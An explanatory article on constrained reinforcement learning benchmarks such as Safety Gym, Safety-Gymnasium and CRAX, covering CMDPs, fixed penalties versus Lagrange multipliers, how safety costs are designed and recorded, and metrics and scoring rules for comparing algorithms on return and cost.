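# Safety Cost and Task Performance in Constrained Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks, with the Oracle as Reference Point

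## Constrained reinforcement learning and its test environments

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a piece of software, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its surroundings and takes an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, to increase the total reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, the environment also returns a cost, a number that records unsafe behaviour. The aim is to find a policy that gets as much reward as possible while keeping the total cost within a limit.

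Much of the research uses benchmarks descended from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks for studying safe exploration. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced these tasks. Exploration can be unsafe because an agent that learns by trial and error will try some dangerous actions, which do no harm in a simulator but could injure someone in a factory.

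### One task in detail

Safety Gym's simplest robot, Point, moves on a flat plane with one actuator for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. In the Goal task it has to reach a marked circle. Once it arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere and the rest of the layout stays the same. At level 1 the arena also holds eight hazards and one vase, according to the *Goal* documentation page of Safety-Gymnasium, Safety Gym's successor. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a route. It detects objects with simulated lidar, which gives 16 readings around the robot for each kind of object.

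The reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = \beta\,(D_{t-1} - D_t) + R_{\text{goal}}\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{goal reached}],$$

where $D_t$ is the distance to the goal and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. Driving towards the goal earns a little, driving away loses a little, and arriving earns a bonus. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the sum of its rewards is the return.

The hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can drive across. In the Safety Gym benchmark, each step inside a hazard has a cost of 1 and each step outside has a cost of 0, so a robot that spends 60 of its 1,000 steps inside hazards has an episodic cost of 60. The straight line to the next goal often crosses a hazard, and an agent that learns from reward alone has no reason to go round. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) plots single episodes on a harder version of the task. An agent trained only on reward cut through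 the hazards and reached 33 goals, while one trained to keep its cost within a budget went round most of them and reached 31.

Ray and colleagues set the budget at 25 in all their constrained experiments, which allows an average of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000. Safety Gym supplies the costs, but the system's designer chooses the threshold. Later benchmarks kept 25 as their default.

### The constrained Markov decision process

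The standard model behind such tasks is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next, a reward function, one or more cost functions, and a budget $d$ for each cost. With a single cost, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d,$$

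where $\pi$ is the policy and $\tau$ is an episode that the policy produces. A policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible. An infeasible policy is not a solution, however high its return.

The constraint applies to the average cost across episodes. A policy with a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 50 in the other half satisfies a budget of 25, although half its episodes exceed it. Where that is unacceptable, researchers use stricter constraints, such as a cap on the probability of a costly episode, a limit on the average cost of the worst episodes, or a separate limit in every state. Ray and colleagues mention all of these but test only the average, and they combine every kind of unsafe contact into one cost.

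Papers also differ in how they write the sums. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines return and cost with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which gives later steps less weight. Tomilin and colleagues do the same but report undiscounted totals. The choice affects how much cost a budget allows. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a steady cost of 0.25 per step has a discounted sum of about 25, but its undiscounted sum over 1,000 steps is 250, ten times the usual limit.

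### Why designers separate "do" from "don't"

Ray and colleagues give two reasons to use a constraint rather than combining rewards for reaching goals with penalties for hazards in one function. First, no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training starts. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a penalty that produces a safe policy by the end of training does not guarantee safe behaviour during training.

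They also argue that safety requirements have a threshold, past which a lower cost no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. A budget marks that threshold, whereas a deduction from the reward keeps encouraging more caution. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the release announcement, summarizes the case: "we pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs". For a self-driving car, the designer would choose an acceptable collision rate, and the training process would set the size of the penalty.

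The main objection to constrained reinforcement learning is that somebody still has to write the cost function, and can easily write it badly. At level 1 of the Goal task, for example, the arena contains a vase but touching it incurs no cost, so a policy can knock it about in every episode and still have a perfect safety record. For anyone who cared about the vase, this cost function would be wrong, and no constrained algorithm would detect the error. Critics therefore hold, in the words of Ray and colleagues, that constrained reinforcement learning is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it", alignment being the problem of getting an agent to behave as its users intend.

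They reply that constraints can be combined with methods that learn from people, because a technique that infers a reward function from human judgments can infer a cost function in the same way. They also conjecture that separating safety costs from task rewards makes the safety part easier to learn and reuse. For example, a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little help with another.

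This argument concedes the objection to hand-written costs, since it relies on learned ones instead. The claim about reuse is plausible, but Ray and colleagues ran no experiment with a learned cost and left the combination to future work. A more modest benefit of the separation, which needs no conjecture, is that anyone can check a stated budget. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make this argument for deep learning in general in *Position*, because raising a limit visibly changes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty weight also relaxes it but can pass for routine tuning.

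### Training with a fixed penalty

The simplest way to train on a cost is to subtract it from the reward. The designer picks a constant $w$ and trains an ordinary algorithm on $r_t - w\,c_t$. Ramirez and colleagues accept this method when the cost reflects a soft preference rather than a firm requirement. However, $w$ only sets how much reward offsets a unit of cost, and doesn't directly control how much cost the trained policy incurs.

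Tomilin and colleagues trained with a penalty weight of $w = 1$ on the three difficulty levels of their Point Goal task, where the budget was 25. The final episodic cost was 10.2 at level 1, 50.2 at level 2 and 87.5 at level 3. At level 1 the penalty was too severe. The agent used less than half the budget and earned a return of 27.1, while a method that used nearly all of it earned 34.3. At the harder levels the same weight was far too mild.

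The usual remedy is to train again with another weight, which takes a full training run each time. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, a search for the weight that would leave a neural network with half its parameters took seven runs. In some problems no weight works. They give the example of minimising $\cos x$ on the interval from 0 to $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x \le \epsilon$, for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The answer is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$. If a penalty replaces the constraint, the task becomes minimising $\cos x + w \sin x$. For any $w$ below 1 the minimum is at $x = \pi/2$, which breaks the constraint, and for any $w$ above 1 it is at $x = 0$, which is stricter than necessary. At $w = 1$ the two endpoints tie, so no choice of $w$ gives the correct answer, which lies between them. The example proves that this failure is possible, but it involves no agent, so it doesn't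 show how often the failure occurs in reinforcement learning.

### Training with a Lagrange multiplier

The alternative is to let the penalty weight move during training. The weight is then a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as "a learned price of constraint violation". Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

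$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_c - d)\big).$$

Here $\hat{J}_c$ is the average episodic cost in the latest batch and $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose the budget is 25, $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\eta$ is 0.01, and three successive batches have costs of 60, 30 and 20.

| Update | Observed cost | Cost minus budget | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | +35 | +0.35 | 0.35 |
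| 2 | 30 | +5 | +0.05 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 20 | −5 | −0.05 | 0.35 |

Before the first update, the agent receives no penalty for entering a hazard. Afterwards, each step inside one subtracts 0.35 from the reward used in training, and the agent begins to steer away. At the second update, the cost has halved to 30, but the penalty still rises because the cost is over the budget. The penalty falls only when the cost drops to 20, which lets the agent take slightly more risk. With $\eta = 0$, the penalty would stay at its starting value, which is exactly the fixed penalty, as Ramirez and colleagues note.

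The example also shows a weakness of the multiplier, which reacts late because it adds up past errors. If the cost stayed at 20, the multiplier would need seven more updates to return to zero, and the agent would be overcautious in the meantime. The cost could then climb again before the multiplier caught up. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reduces this swing by adding two terms from control engineering. A proportional term responds to the size of the current excess, and a derivative term responds when the cost is rising, before it has crossed the limit.

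PPO-Lagrangian, the most common constrained baseline, adds the multiplier $\lambda$ to PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update. PPO estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in the same state. PPO-Lagrangian estimates one advantage for reward, $A_R$, and another for cost, $A_C$, and updates the policy to increase $A_R - \lambda A_C$. An action that gains reward but leads into a hazard scores lower as $\lambda$ grows.

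On the Point Goal task where the fixed penalty failed, Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian finished within the budget at all three levels, with costs of 24.9, 7.3 and 18.8. The 7.3 shows that the method can also be too cautious. Researchers differ somewhat on how much tuning it needs. Ji and colleagues call Lagrangian methods sensitive to their settings because a high initial penalty weight can keep the agent from learning the task, a low one delays safe behaviour, and a large step size makes the cost oscillate. In the tests of Tomilin and colleagues, a tenfold increase in the step size moved the final cost on Point Goal only from 24.5 to 25.0, but on a robot-arm task it raised the cost from 24.0 to 28.3, over the limit.

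The multiplier also does not fully resolve the complaint about safety during training. Implementations usually start $\lambda$ at or near zero, so cost has almost no effect on what the agent learns from its first batches.

### The environments and what they return

Safety Gym combines three robots (Point, the wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo) with three tasks: Goal, Button (pressing the highlighted button) and Push (moving a box to a target). Each combination comes at level 1, with some unsafe elements, and at level 2, with many more, which makes 18 constrained environments. Nine level 0 versions contain no unsafe elements and are used for debugging. The unsafe elements include hazards, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins.

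Safety Gym connected to its physics engine, MuJoCo, through software that lost support after 2021. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the suite as Safety-Gymnasium, which connects to MuJoCo directly. They added two robots, tasks with speed limits, and settings with several agents. They also made the rudimentary camera input more realistic and released a library of 16 algorithms with the suite.

CRAX, from Tomilin and colleagues, runs both the simulation and the learning on a graphics processor (GPU). It has eight tasks, eight robot bodies and three difficulty levels, with costs for hazards, speed, height, forbidden contacts and leaving a permitted area. On three tasks it shares with Safety-Gymnasium, an older suite, its peak speed was 25 to 180 times as high. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that an evaluation that took two weeks on CRAX would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

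Scores from different benchmarks may not be comparable even when the tasks share a name. Point Goal at level 1 has eight hazards in Safety-Gymnasium and twelve in CRAX. The cost can also differ. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation page on static objects, *Geom*, describes a hazard cost that grows towards the centre of the circle, whereas Safety Gym's benchmark uses a constant cost of 1.

At each step, the user passes in an action, and Safety Gym returns the next observation, the reward, an end-of-episode flag, and a dictionary containing the total cost and the cost of each kind of unsafe element. Safety-Gymnasium returns the cost as a separate value. In the sample code in its *Basic Usage*, each call returns the observation, reward, cost, two end-of-episode flags, and a dictionary of extra information. The code then sums the rewards to get the return and the costs to get the episodic cost.

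The robot's observation includes the lidar readings but not the cost, so an experimenter can hide the cost from the learning algorithm and still use it to score the result. The agent then detects the hazards but has to learn from another source, such as human judgments, that it should avoid them. To measure its success fairly, we need to compare it with an oracle, a method trained on the cost itself. This setup raises the questions of how much return an agent gives up to stay within a budget and how close an agent that never receives the true cost can come to one that does.

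## Choosing and recording the safety cost

A benchmark's designer decides how much safety cost to assign to an unsafe step. The experimenter then decides which steps and episodes to include and which summary to report. Each of these choices can change which of two policies looks safer.

### What one unsafe step costs

The simplest cost is an indicator like Safety Gym's, which is 1 on an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. Its sum over an episode is the number of unsafe steps, which is easy to interpret but doesn't measure severity. In *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), a simulated racing car incurs a cost of 1 on every step in contact with a barrier, with a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps, so a light scrape and a violent crash of the same duration incur the same total cost.

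A graded cost rises with the severity of the violation. CRAX uses both forms, and Tomilin and colleagues sort its constraints into five types.

| Constraint | Unsafe behaviour | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Hitting a solid obstacle or entering a hazard region | A fixed amount for a collision; in a round region, an amount that grows towards the centre |
| Velocity | Exceeding a speed limit | A fixed amount by default, or an amount proportional to the excess speed |
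| Height | Rising above a ceiling | An amount proportional to the excess height |
| Contact | Putting a restricted foot on the floor | A fixed amount for each foot |
| Boundary | Leaving the permitted area | A fixed amount |

For a round hazard of radius $r$, the graded cost at distance $x$ from the centre is $\max(0,\,1 - x/r)$ times a constant. If the constant is 1, a robot just inside the edge, at $x = 0.9r$, incurs a graded cost of 0.1 per step, while an indicator cost would be 1 per step. A budget of 25 therefore allows 250 such steps under the graded cost but only 25 under the indicator. Changing the form of the cost while keeping the same budget changes the safety requirement.

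A graded cost can make learning easier because it falls as the robot moves towards the edge of a hazard, whereas an indicator cost stays at 1 until the robot is out. Graded costs are harder to interpret, because a total of 25 could mean a short stay near the centre of a hazard or a long one near its edge. An experimenter who trains on a graded cost can still count unsafe steps during evaluation and report both the count and the graded total.

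The designer also decides which objects' contact with hazards counts. In CRAX's Push task, only the robot's contact with hazards has a cost, and the block it pushes can pass through them freely. If the block stood for something fragile, this cost would not include damage to it.

When a task has several kinds of danger, the designer can keep the costs separate or combine them. Safety Gym's total cost can be the sum of the separate costs or an indicator of whether any of them is non-zero. If a robot enters a hazard and hits a moving object in the same step, the sum is 2 and the indicator is 1. Ray and colleagues used the indicator in their experiments.

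A single aggregate cost lets the agent trade one danger for another, since 25 steps in a hazard use as much of the budget as 25 steps of hitting moving objects. Separate budgets prevent this, but somebody has to choose each one, and a Lagrangian method needs a multiplier for each. Even when training uses the aggregate, logging the separate costs is useful because it can reveal behavior the aggregate would hide, such as an agent with a learned cost avoiding hazards but ignoring moving objects.

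### Which steps and episodes to include

Safety costs recorded during training measure how dangerous it was to learn, because the policy is still changing and the agent is still trying things out. Evaluation costs come from running the fixed final policy in new episodes. Tomilin and colleagues used 128 evaluation episodes for each final policy. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, used 100 on small tasks of their own and 10 on Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

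The mismatch between discounted constraints and undiscounted results in the CRAX paper can also arise in an algorithm's settings. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues convert the budget $d$ into a per-step threshold of $d(1-\gamma)$ in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026). With $d = 25$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, their threshold is 0.25 per step, whereas an undiscounted budget of 25 over 1,000 steps allows 0.025 per step.

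Episode length also affects episodic cost. In some simulated robot tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls, so a low episodic cost may only mean that the robot fell early. Eckel and colleagues found that, early in training on a one-legged hopping task, one algorithm had lower episodic costs than another but also much shorter episodes.

### The metrics and their formulas

Suppose an experimenter records $N$ episodes, and episode $i$ lasts $T_i$ steps with costs $c_{i,t}$. The episodic cost and its average are

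$$C_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} c_{i,t}, \qquad \hat{J}_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i.$$

The average $\hat{J}_c$ estimates the quantity that a CMDP limits, so it is the number to compare with the budget. The cost rate divides all the cost incurred in training by the number of training steps:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sum_i T_i}, \quad \text{summed over every training episode.}$$

The violation rate $V$ is the share of episodes that exceed the budget. The catastrophe rate $K$ is the share that exceed four times the budget, which means a cost above 100 when $d = 25$:

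$$V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[C_i > d], \qquad K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[C_i > 4d].$$

The factor of four is a convention, and a designer who knows what level of cost would cause lasting harm should use that level instead.

None of these formulas takes account of the order of unsafe steps within an episode. Eckel and colleagues proposed expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) for this purpose. Let $m_i$ be the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost in episode $i$, and let $D$ be a rollout, the batch of episodes that the agent collects between updates. Then

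$$\text{MCC}_D = \max_{i \in D} \frac{m_i}{T_i}, \qquad \text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{MCC}_D\big].$$

The metric is the share of unsafe steps in each rollout's worst episode, averaged over the rollouts in a chosen part of training. It ranges from 0, when no steps are unsafe, to 1, when every rollout contains an episode in which all steps are unsafe.

### The case for the cost rate

Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate as the measure of safety during training, though they call the choice "nonobvious and potentially controversial". They argue that it corresponds directly to outcomes, since a lower rate means fewer unsafe events per step. Unlike a total, it also allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths. It can also be checked against the budget. If an average episode lasts $T_{\text{ep}}$ steps, the average training episode stayed within the budget when $\rho_c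 T_{\text{ep}} \le d$. With $d = 25$ and 1,000-step episodes, the budget corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025.

They admit that the cost rate ignores instability. A run whose episodic cost swings between 0 and 50 has the same rate, 0.025, as a run that stays at 25, although the steady run is clearly preferable.

They also concede that a much longer run could hide a bad start in the average. Suppose an agent has a cost rate of 0.1 for its first million steps and 0.01 after that. If training stops at 2 million steps, the overall rate is 0.055, more than twice the level that matches the budget. If it continues to 10 million, the rate falls to 0.019, which looks acceptable. Yet the longer run contains 190,000 unsafe steps, compared with 110,000 in the shorter one. Comparisons of cost rates are therefore most reliable between runs of equal length.

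An alternative is to count only the cost above the budget. Tomilin and colleagues do this with a measure they call cumulative violation. If $\hat{C}(t)$ is the episodic cost after $t$ of $M$ training steps, it is

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{dM}\int_0^M \max\big(\hat{C}(t) - d,\; 0\big)\,dt.$$

The run that swings evenly between 0 and 50 scores 0.5, because it overshot by half the budget on average, and the steady run scores 0. On CRAX's Humanoid Velocity task, where a two-legged robot must keep to a speed limit, all four constrained algorithms in the comparison finished within the budget, but this measure showed that three had exceeded it during training. P3O, which raises its penalty as violations occur, overshot by more than the whole budget on average.

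Ray and colleagues argued against measuring only the cost above a threshold, because equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk, whether or not they fall below the threshold. That is a good reason to prefer the cost rate when every unsafe step could injure someone. The excess is more useful for checking whether an algorithm kept to its constraint as it learned. Reporting both measures takes little extra work.

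### Equal averages, different risks

Suppose the budget is 25 and each episode has 1,000 steps. Policy A has a cost of 25 in every episode. Policy B has a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth.

| | Average episodic cost | Cost per step | Violation rate | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 25 | 0.025 | 0% | 0% |
| Policy B | 25 | 0.025 | 10% | 10% |

Both policies are feasible, and no measure based on averages can distinguish them. The violation rate can, but it ignores how far each episode goes over budget. A policy with a cost of 26 in every episode has a violation rate of 100%, although it is only slightly over budget and never comes near 250. Lagrangian methods also tend to hold the average cost close to the budget, so if costs vary evenly around it, about half the episodes will be violations even when training has worked as intended. A high violation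 rate with a catastrophe rate of zero usually means that the overshoots are small.

Policy B's costly episodes are also easy to miss in a small sample. With 10 episodes, there is a 35% chance that none is costly and the policy appears perfectly safe. With 128 episodes that chance is negligible, but the estimated average cost still has a standard error of about 6.6 on a true value of 25.

Trained agents can have similarly uneven costs. On Safety-Gymnasium's Point Goal task, Eckel and colleagues report both the average cost over all evaluation episodes and the average over the worst half. For CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization), these were 42.6 and 85.2. The second is exactly twice the first, so the other half of the episodes must have had no cost.

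With an indicator cost, two episodes that each contain 25 unsafe steps both have an episodic cost of 25, and neither counts as a violation. In one, the robot might clip the edges of hazards 25 times, for one step each time. In the other, it might drive into a hazard and stay there for 25 steps. The episodes differ only in their longest unsafe run, which is 1 step in the first and 25 in the second, so they contribute 0.001 and 0.025 to EMCC.

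### EMCC on trained agents

Eckel and colleagues tested five algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks and on Circle2D, a small task set of their own, with three training runs each. They calculated EMCC separately for each third of training. In Circle2D, an agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a circle, but most of the circle is forbidden. An episode lasts 50 steps and the budget is 5.

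WCSAC is an algorithm that limits the average cost of the worst episodes. At the hardest level, it and CPO had the same cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, or runs of roughly 10 and 25 steps, and Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely. But WCSAC's final policy was safer, with an average cost of 0.01, compared with 8.28 for CPO, which is over the budget. Safety during training and safety of the final policy therefore need separate measurements.

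A low EMCC can also mislead. TRPO-Lag, which combines an older relative of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, had one of the lowest late values at the same level, 0.19. It had stopped exploring and was crossing the forbidden area by the shortest route. Its final policy had an average cost of 9, and 9 consecutive steps out of 50 is 0.18, almost exactly the recorded EMCC. Eckel and colleagues therefore advise reading the metric alongside the episodic cost curve, which would show this agent permanently over the limit.

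The metric uses the worst episode in each rollout, which complicates comparisons between types of algorithm. In these experiments CPO and TRPO-Lag collected at least 10 episodes per rollout, while the other three algorithms collected one. The worst of 10 episodes will usually be worse than a single episode, so the metric is biased against CPO and TRPO-Lag. CPO's advantage over WCSAC holds despite this bias, but the bias may partly explain why, in another of the study's examples, TRPO-Lag had a higher EMCC than an algorithm with twice its cost rate.

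The premise that one long violation is worse than many short ones also depends on the danger. It suits overheating or speeding, where harm builds up with exposure. If the harm comes from the moment of impact, 25 separate contacts may cause 25 injuries, while one contact lasting 25 steps may cause only one. EMCC would then rank the two episodes in the wrong order, so an experimenter should count separate entries into danger instead.

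### Violation-depth profiles

Milosevic and colleagues describe the whole distribution of accumulated cost instead of a single summary. Let $G_t$ be the cost that an episode has accumulated by step $t$. Their violation-depth profile is

$$\Omega_\pi(b) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{G_t \ge b\}\Big].$$

Multiplying this by $1-\gamma$ gives the probability that the accumulated cost has reached $b$ at a randomly chosen time, with earlier times more likely. The area under that probability curve equals the expected discounted cost. If policies A and B incurred all their cost at the start of an episode, A's curve would stay at 1 up to $b = 25$ and then drop to 0, while B's would stay at 0.1 up to $b = 250$. Both areas are 25, but the shapes show that B has the rare, severe episodes.

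Milosevic and colleagues developed the profile to test the limits of their training method. The method reduces the credit that the agent receives for the current reward and all later ones after each violation, without keeping a running total of cost. They prove that this matches an ordinary cost budget if the probability curve falls exponentially from 1 as $e^{-b/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the expected discounted cost.

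They measured the profiles of agents trained on reward alone in eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. HalfCheetah and Ant, two running robots with speed limits, came closest to the required form, with fitted curves that started at 0.81 and 0.77. The curve for CarButton, a navigation task, was almost perfectly exponential but started at only 0.21. In PointPush, only 11% of episodes had any cost. The expected discounted cost was 4.8, while the fitted depth scale $\tau$ was 89.9, so the average was not typical of either the many episodes without cost or the few with it. PointGoal was similar, with cost in 13% of episodes. On tasks like these, an experimenter needs many evaluation episodes before trusting an average.

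The profile had mixed success in predicting how well the new method would train. Both versions of the method finished with average costs below 2 on HalfCheetah and Ant and above 300 on CarButton, against a budget of 25. But both also met the budget easily on Humanoid, whose profile was far from the required form. Milosevic and colleagues accept that a poor match does not mean the method will fail. They call the test inconclusive for Humanoid, PointGoal and PointPush because violations were so rare. The evidence therefore supports using the profile to describe risk more than it supports using it to choose an algorithm.

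### Average cost and safety at every step

All these metrics describe how often and how badly an agent behaves unsafely. The standard CMDP doesn't require the agent to avoid unsafe behaviour entirely, because it limits only average cost. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023) call this "too soft" in *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*. They limit the number of unsafe steps in each episode and aim to push that limit towards zero.

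The two requirements are equivalent when the budget is zero. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if every step is safe with probability one. The requirements differ for any positive budget. For example, a budget of 25 allows 25 unsafe steps at any moment, including the most dangerous one.

Milosevic and colleagues argue that budgets suit quantities such as fuel or total exposure, where using less now leaves more for later. Budgets suit limits on speed or joint torque less well, since an hour of careful driving doesn't make the next minute of speeding safe. For such limits, the natural constraint is $c_t \le \epsilon$ at every step $t$, with a graded cost $c_t$ and a small tolerance $\epsilon$.

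When a budget must hold in every episode, whether an action is allowed depends on the cost already incurred. Suppose the budget is 1 and two routes lead to the same junction, one with a cost of 0 and the other with a cost of 1. A further action with a cost of 1 is allowed after the first route but not after the second. An agent that observes only the junction cannot tell which route it took, so its observation must also include the remaining budget.

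A constraint on each starting state falls between a constraint on the average and one on every single step. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feasible Actor-Critic* that a constraint on the average over starting states lets particular ones be unsafe and doesn't reveal which. They use emergency braking as an example. A car that can slow down by at most 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it starts 30 metres from an obstacle, no policy can prevent a crash. At 60 metres a crash is avoidable, but an average constraint may tolerate it as long as other starts are safe enough.

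Ma and colleagues therefore require the expected cost to stay within the budget from every starting state where that is possible. They call this "statewise" safety, but the expected cost is still an average over what happens after the start. Zhan and colleagues use the same word for avoiding unsafe states at each step, so readers have to check the formula to see which meaning applies.

Stricter constraints cannot always be satisfied. In some situations, as in the braking example, a violation is already unavoidable, so a requirement of perfect safety has no solution. An agent that learns what is unsafe by trial and error also cannot satisfy a per-step constraint during training. Zhan and colleagues train a function to separate safe from unsafe states and use it to steer the policy away from the unsafe ones, but they state that their method gives no formal guarantee. In most benchmark comparisons,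 algorithms still train on a constraint on the average cost, so the metrics for severe episodes are needed to detect what that constraint permits.

### Which metric to report

| Question | Metric | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| How much unsafe behaviour did training involve? | Cost rate | Swings in cost, and a bad start diluted by a long run |
| Did the algorithm keep to the budget while learning? | Cumulative violation | Unsafe steps within the budget |
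| Is the final policy feasible? | Average episodic cost in new episodes | Rare, severe episodes |
| How often does an episode exceed the budget? | Violation rate | The size of the excess |
| Are there rare, severe episodes? | Catastrophe rate, or the average cost of the worst episodes | Events too rare for the number of episodes tested |
| Does the agent remain in danger for long periods? | EMCC, beside the episodic cost curve | Many short violations |

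An agent that stands still in a safe place gets a perfect result on every metric in the table, so the metrics mean little without the return. For a comparison with an oracle, the experimenter should calculate the metrics from the true cost for both methods, with the same budget and the same number of evaluation episodes. The simplest approach is to save the length of each episode and the true cost of every step, separately for each kind of danger. The experimenter can then calculate every metric in the table without another training run.

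## Scoring algorithms on return and cost together

Ranking algorithms requires combining the return, episodic cost and cost rate from each training run, and the benchmarks do this in different ways. Their rules give the same winner when one algorithm is clearly better, but can give different winners when results are close or one algorithm is much more cautious than another.

### Feasible policies first, then dominance

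Ray and colleagues compare agents within one environment by two rules. First, every agent that exceeds the budget ranks below every agent that keeps to it, whatever their returns. Second, between two feasible agents trained for the same number of steps, one dominates the other if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is at least as good on the other measure. Suppose four agents have these results under a budget of 25:

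| Agent | Return | Final episodic cost | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 24 | 0.030 |
| B | 18 | 22 | 0.024 |
| C | 17 | 15 | 0.028 |
| D | 30 | 40 | 0.050 |

D comes last because it is infeasible. B dominates C, with a higher return and a lower cost rate. C's final policy is the safest of the four, but this doesn't improve its rank, because final cost only determines whether an agent is feasible. A and B cannot be ranked against each other, because A has a higher return but B was safer during training. Choosing between them requires deciding how much return to give up for safer training, which the rules don't specify.

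Ranking feasible agents above infeasible ones follows from the definition of a CMDP, but it makes the ranking change abruptly at the budget. With a budget of 25, an agent with a cost of 25.1 and an excellent return ranks below one that stands still. The rules also don't rank infeasible agents against each other, which matters on hard tasks where every method exceeds the budget.

### Safety Gym's three normalised scores

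Returns from different environments have different scales, so averaging them directly would let the environments with the largest numbers decide the result. Ray and colleagues therefore express each result relative to an unconstrained reference, an agent trained in the same environment with ordinary PPO. If that agent finishes with return $J_r^E$, episodic cost $J_c^E$ and cost rate $\rho_c^E$ in environment $E$, the three scores for a tested run are

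$$\bar{J}_r = \frac{J_r}{J_r^E}, \qquad \bar{M}_c = \frac{\max(0,\; J_c - d)}{\max(\epsilon,\; J_c^E - d)}, \qquad \bar{\rho}_c = \frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^E},$$

with $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$. They are the normalised return, the normalised violation and the normalised cost rate, and PPO scores 1 on all three as long as its own cost is over the budget.

Suppose the cost budget is 25, PPO has a return of 25 and a cost of 60, and the tested method has a return of 12 and a cost of 30. The normalised return is 12/25 = 0.48. The tested method's cost is 5 over the budget and PPO's is 35 over, so the normalised violation is 5/35 = 0.143. The method has removed about 86% of PPO's excess cost and kept 48% of its return, but it is still infeasible.

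To compare algorithms, Ray and colleagues average the scores over environments and seeds and apply the same two rules to the averages. The average violation should be zero "or within noise of zero". The allowance for noise is necessary because a run below the budget scores 0 and cannot offset a run above it. If two seeds finish with costs of 20 and 30, their average cost meets the budget of 25, yet their average violation is 0.071 with the PPO reference above. A small positive score can therefore come from a method that meets the budget on average, or from one serious failure, since a violation of 0.47 in one of 18 environments and zero in the rest averages 0.026.

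A given overshoot produces a smaller violation score the further PPO's cost exceeds the budget. An overshoot of 1 scores 0.029 if PPO's cost is 60 but only 0.006 if it is 200. If PPO stays within the budget, the denominator is $\epsilon$ and an overshoot of 1 scores a million. An experimenter who uses the formula on a new benchmark should first check that the reference agent is over the budget in every environment.

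### The 2019 Safety Gym results

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms in all 18 constrained environments, with a budget of 25 and three seeds. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps and the four-legged Doggo for 100 million. Two of the algorithms, PPO and TRPO, ignored the cost. Two added a Lagrange multiplier to them, and the fifth, CPO, calculates its penalty from scratch at every update. The averages at the end of training were:

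| Algorithm | Normalised return | Normalised violation | Normalised cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO kept more than twice as much return as either Lagrangian method, but it removed only about 40% of PPO's excess cost, so it ranks below both. This result contradicted the paper that introduced CPO, where CPO enforced constraints better than a Lagrangian method. Ray and colleagues attribute the failure to approximation errors in CPO's updates and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the earlier test tasks. They also left out a learned failure predictor that the original CPO experiments used.

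Between the two Lagrangian methods, TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian had the slightly lower cost rate. By the dominance rule, neither wins.

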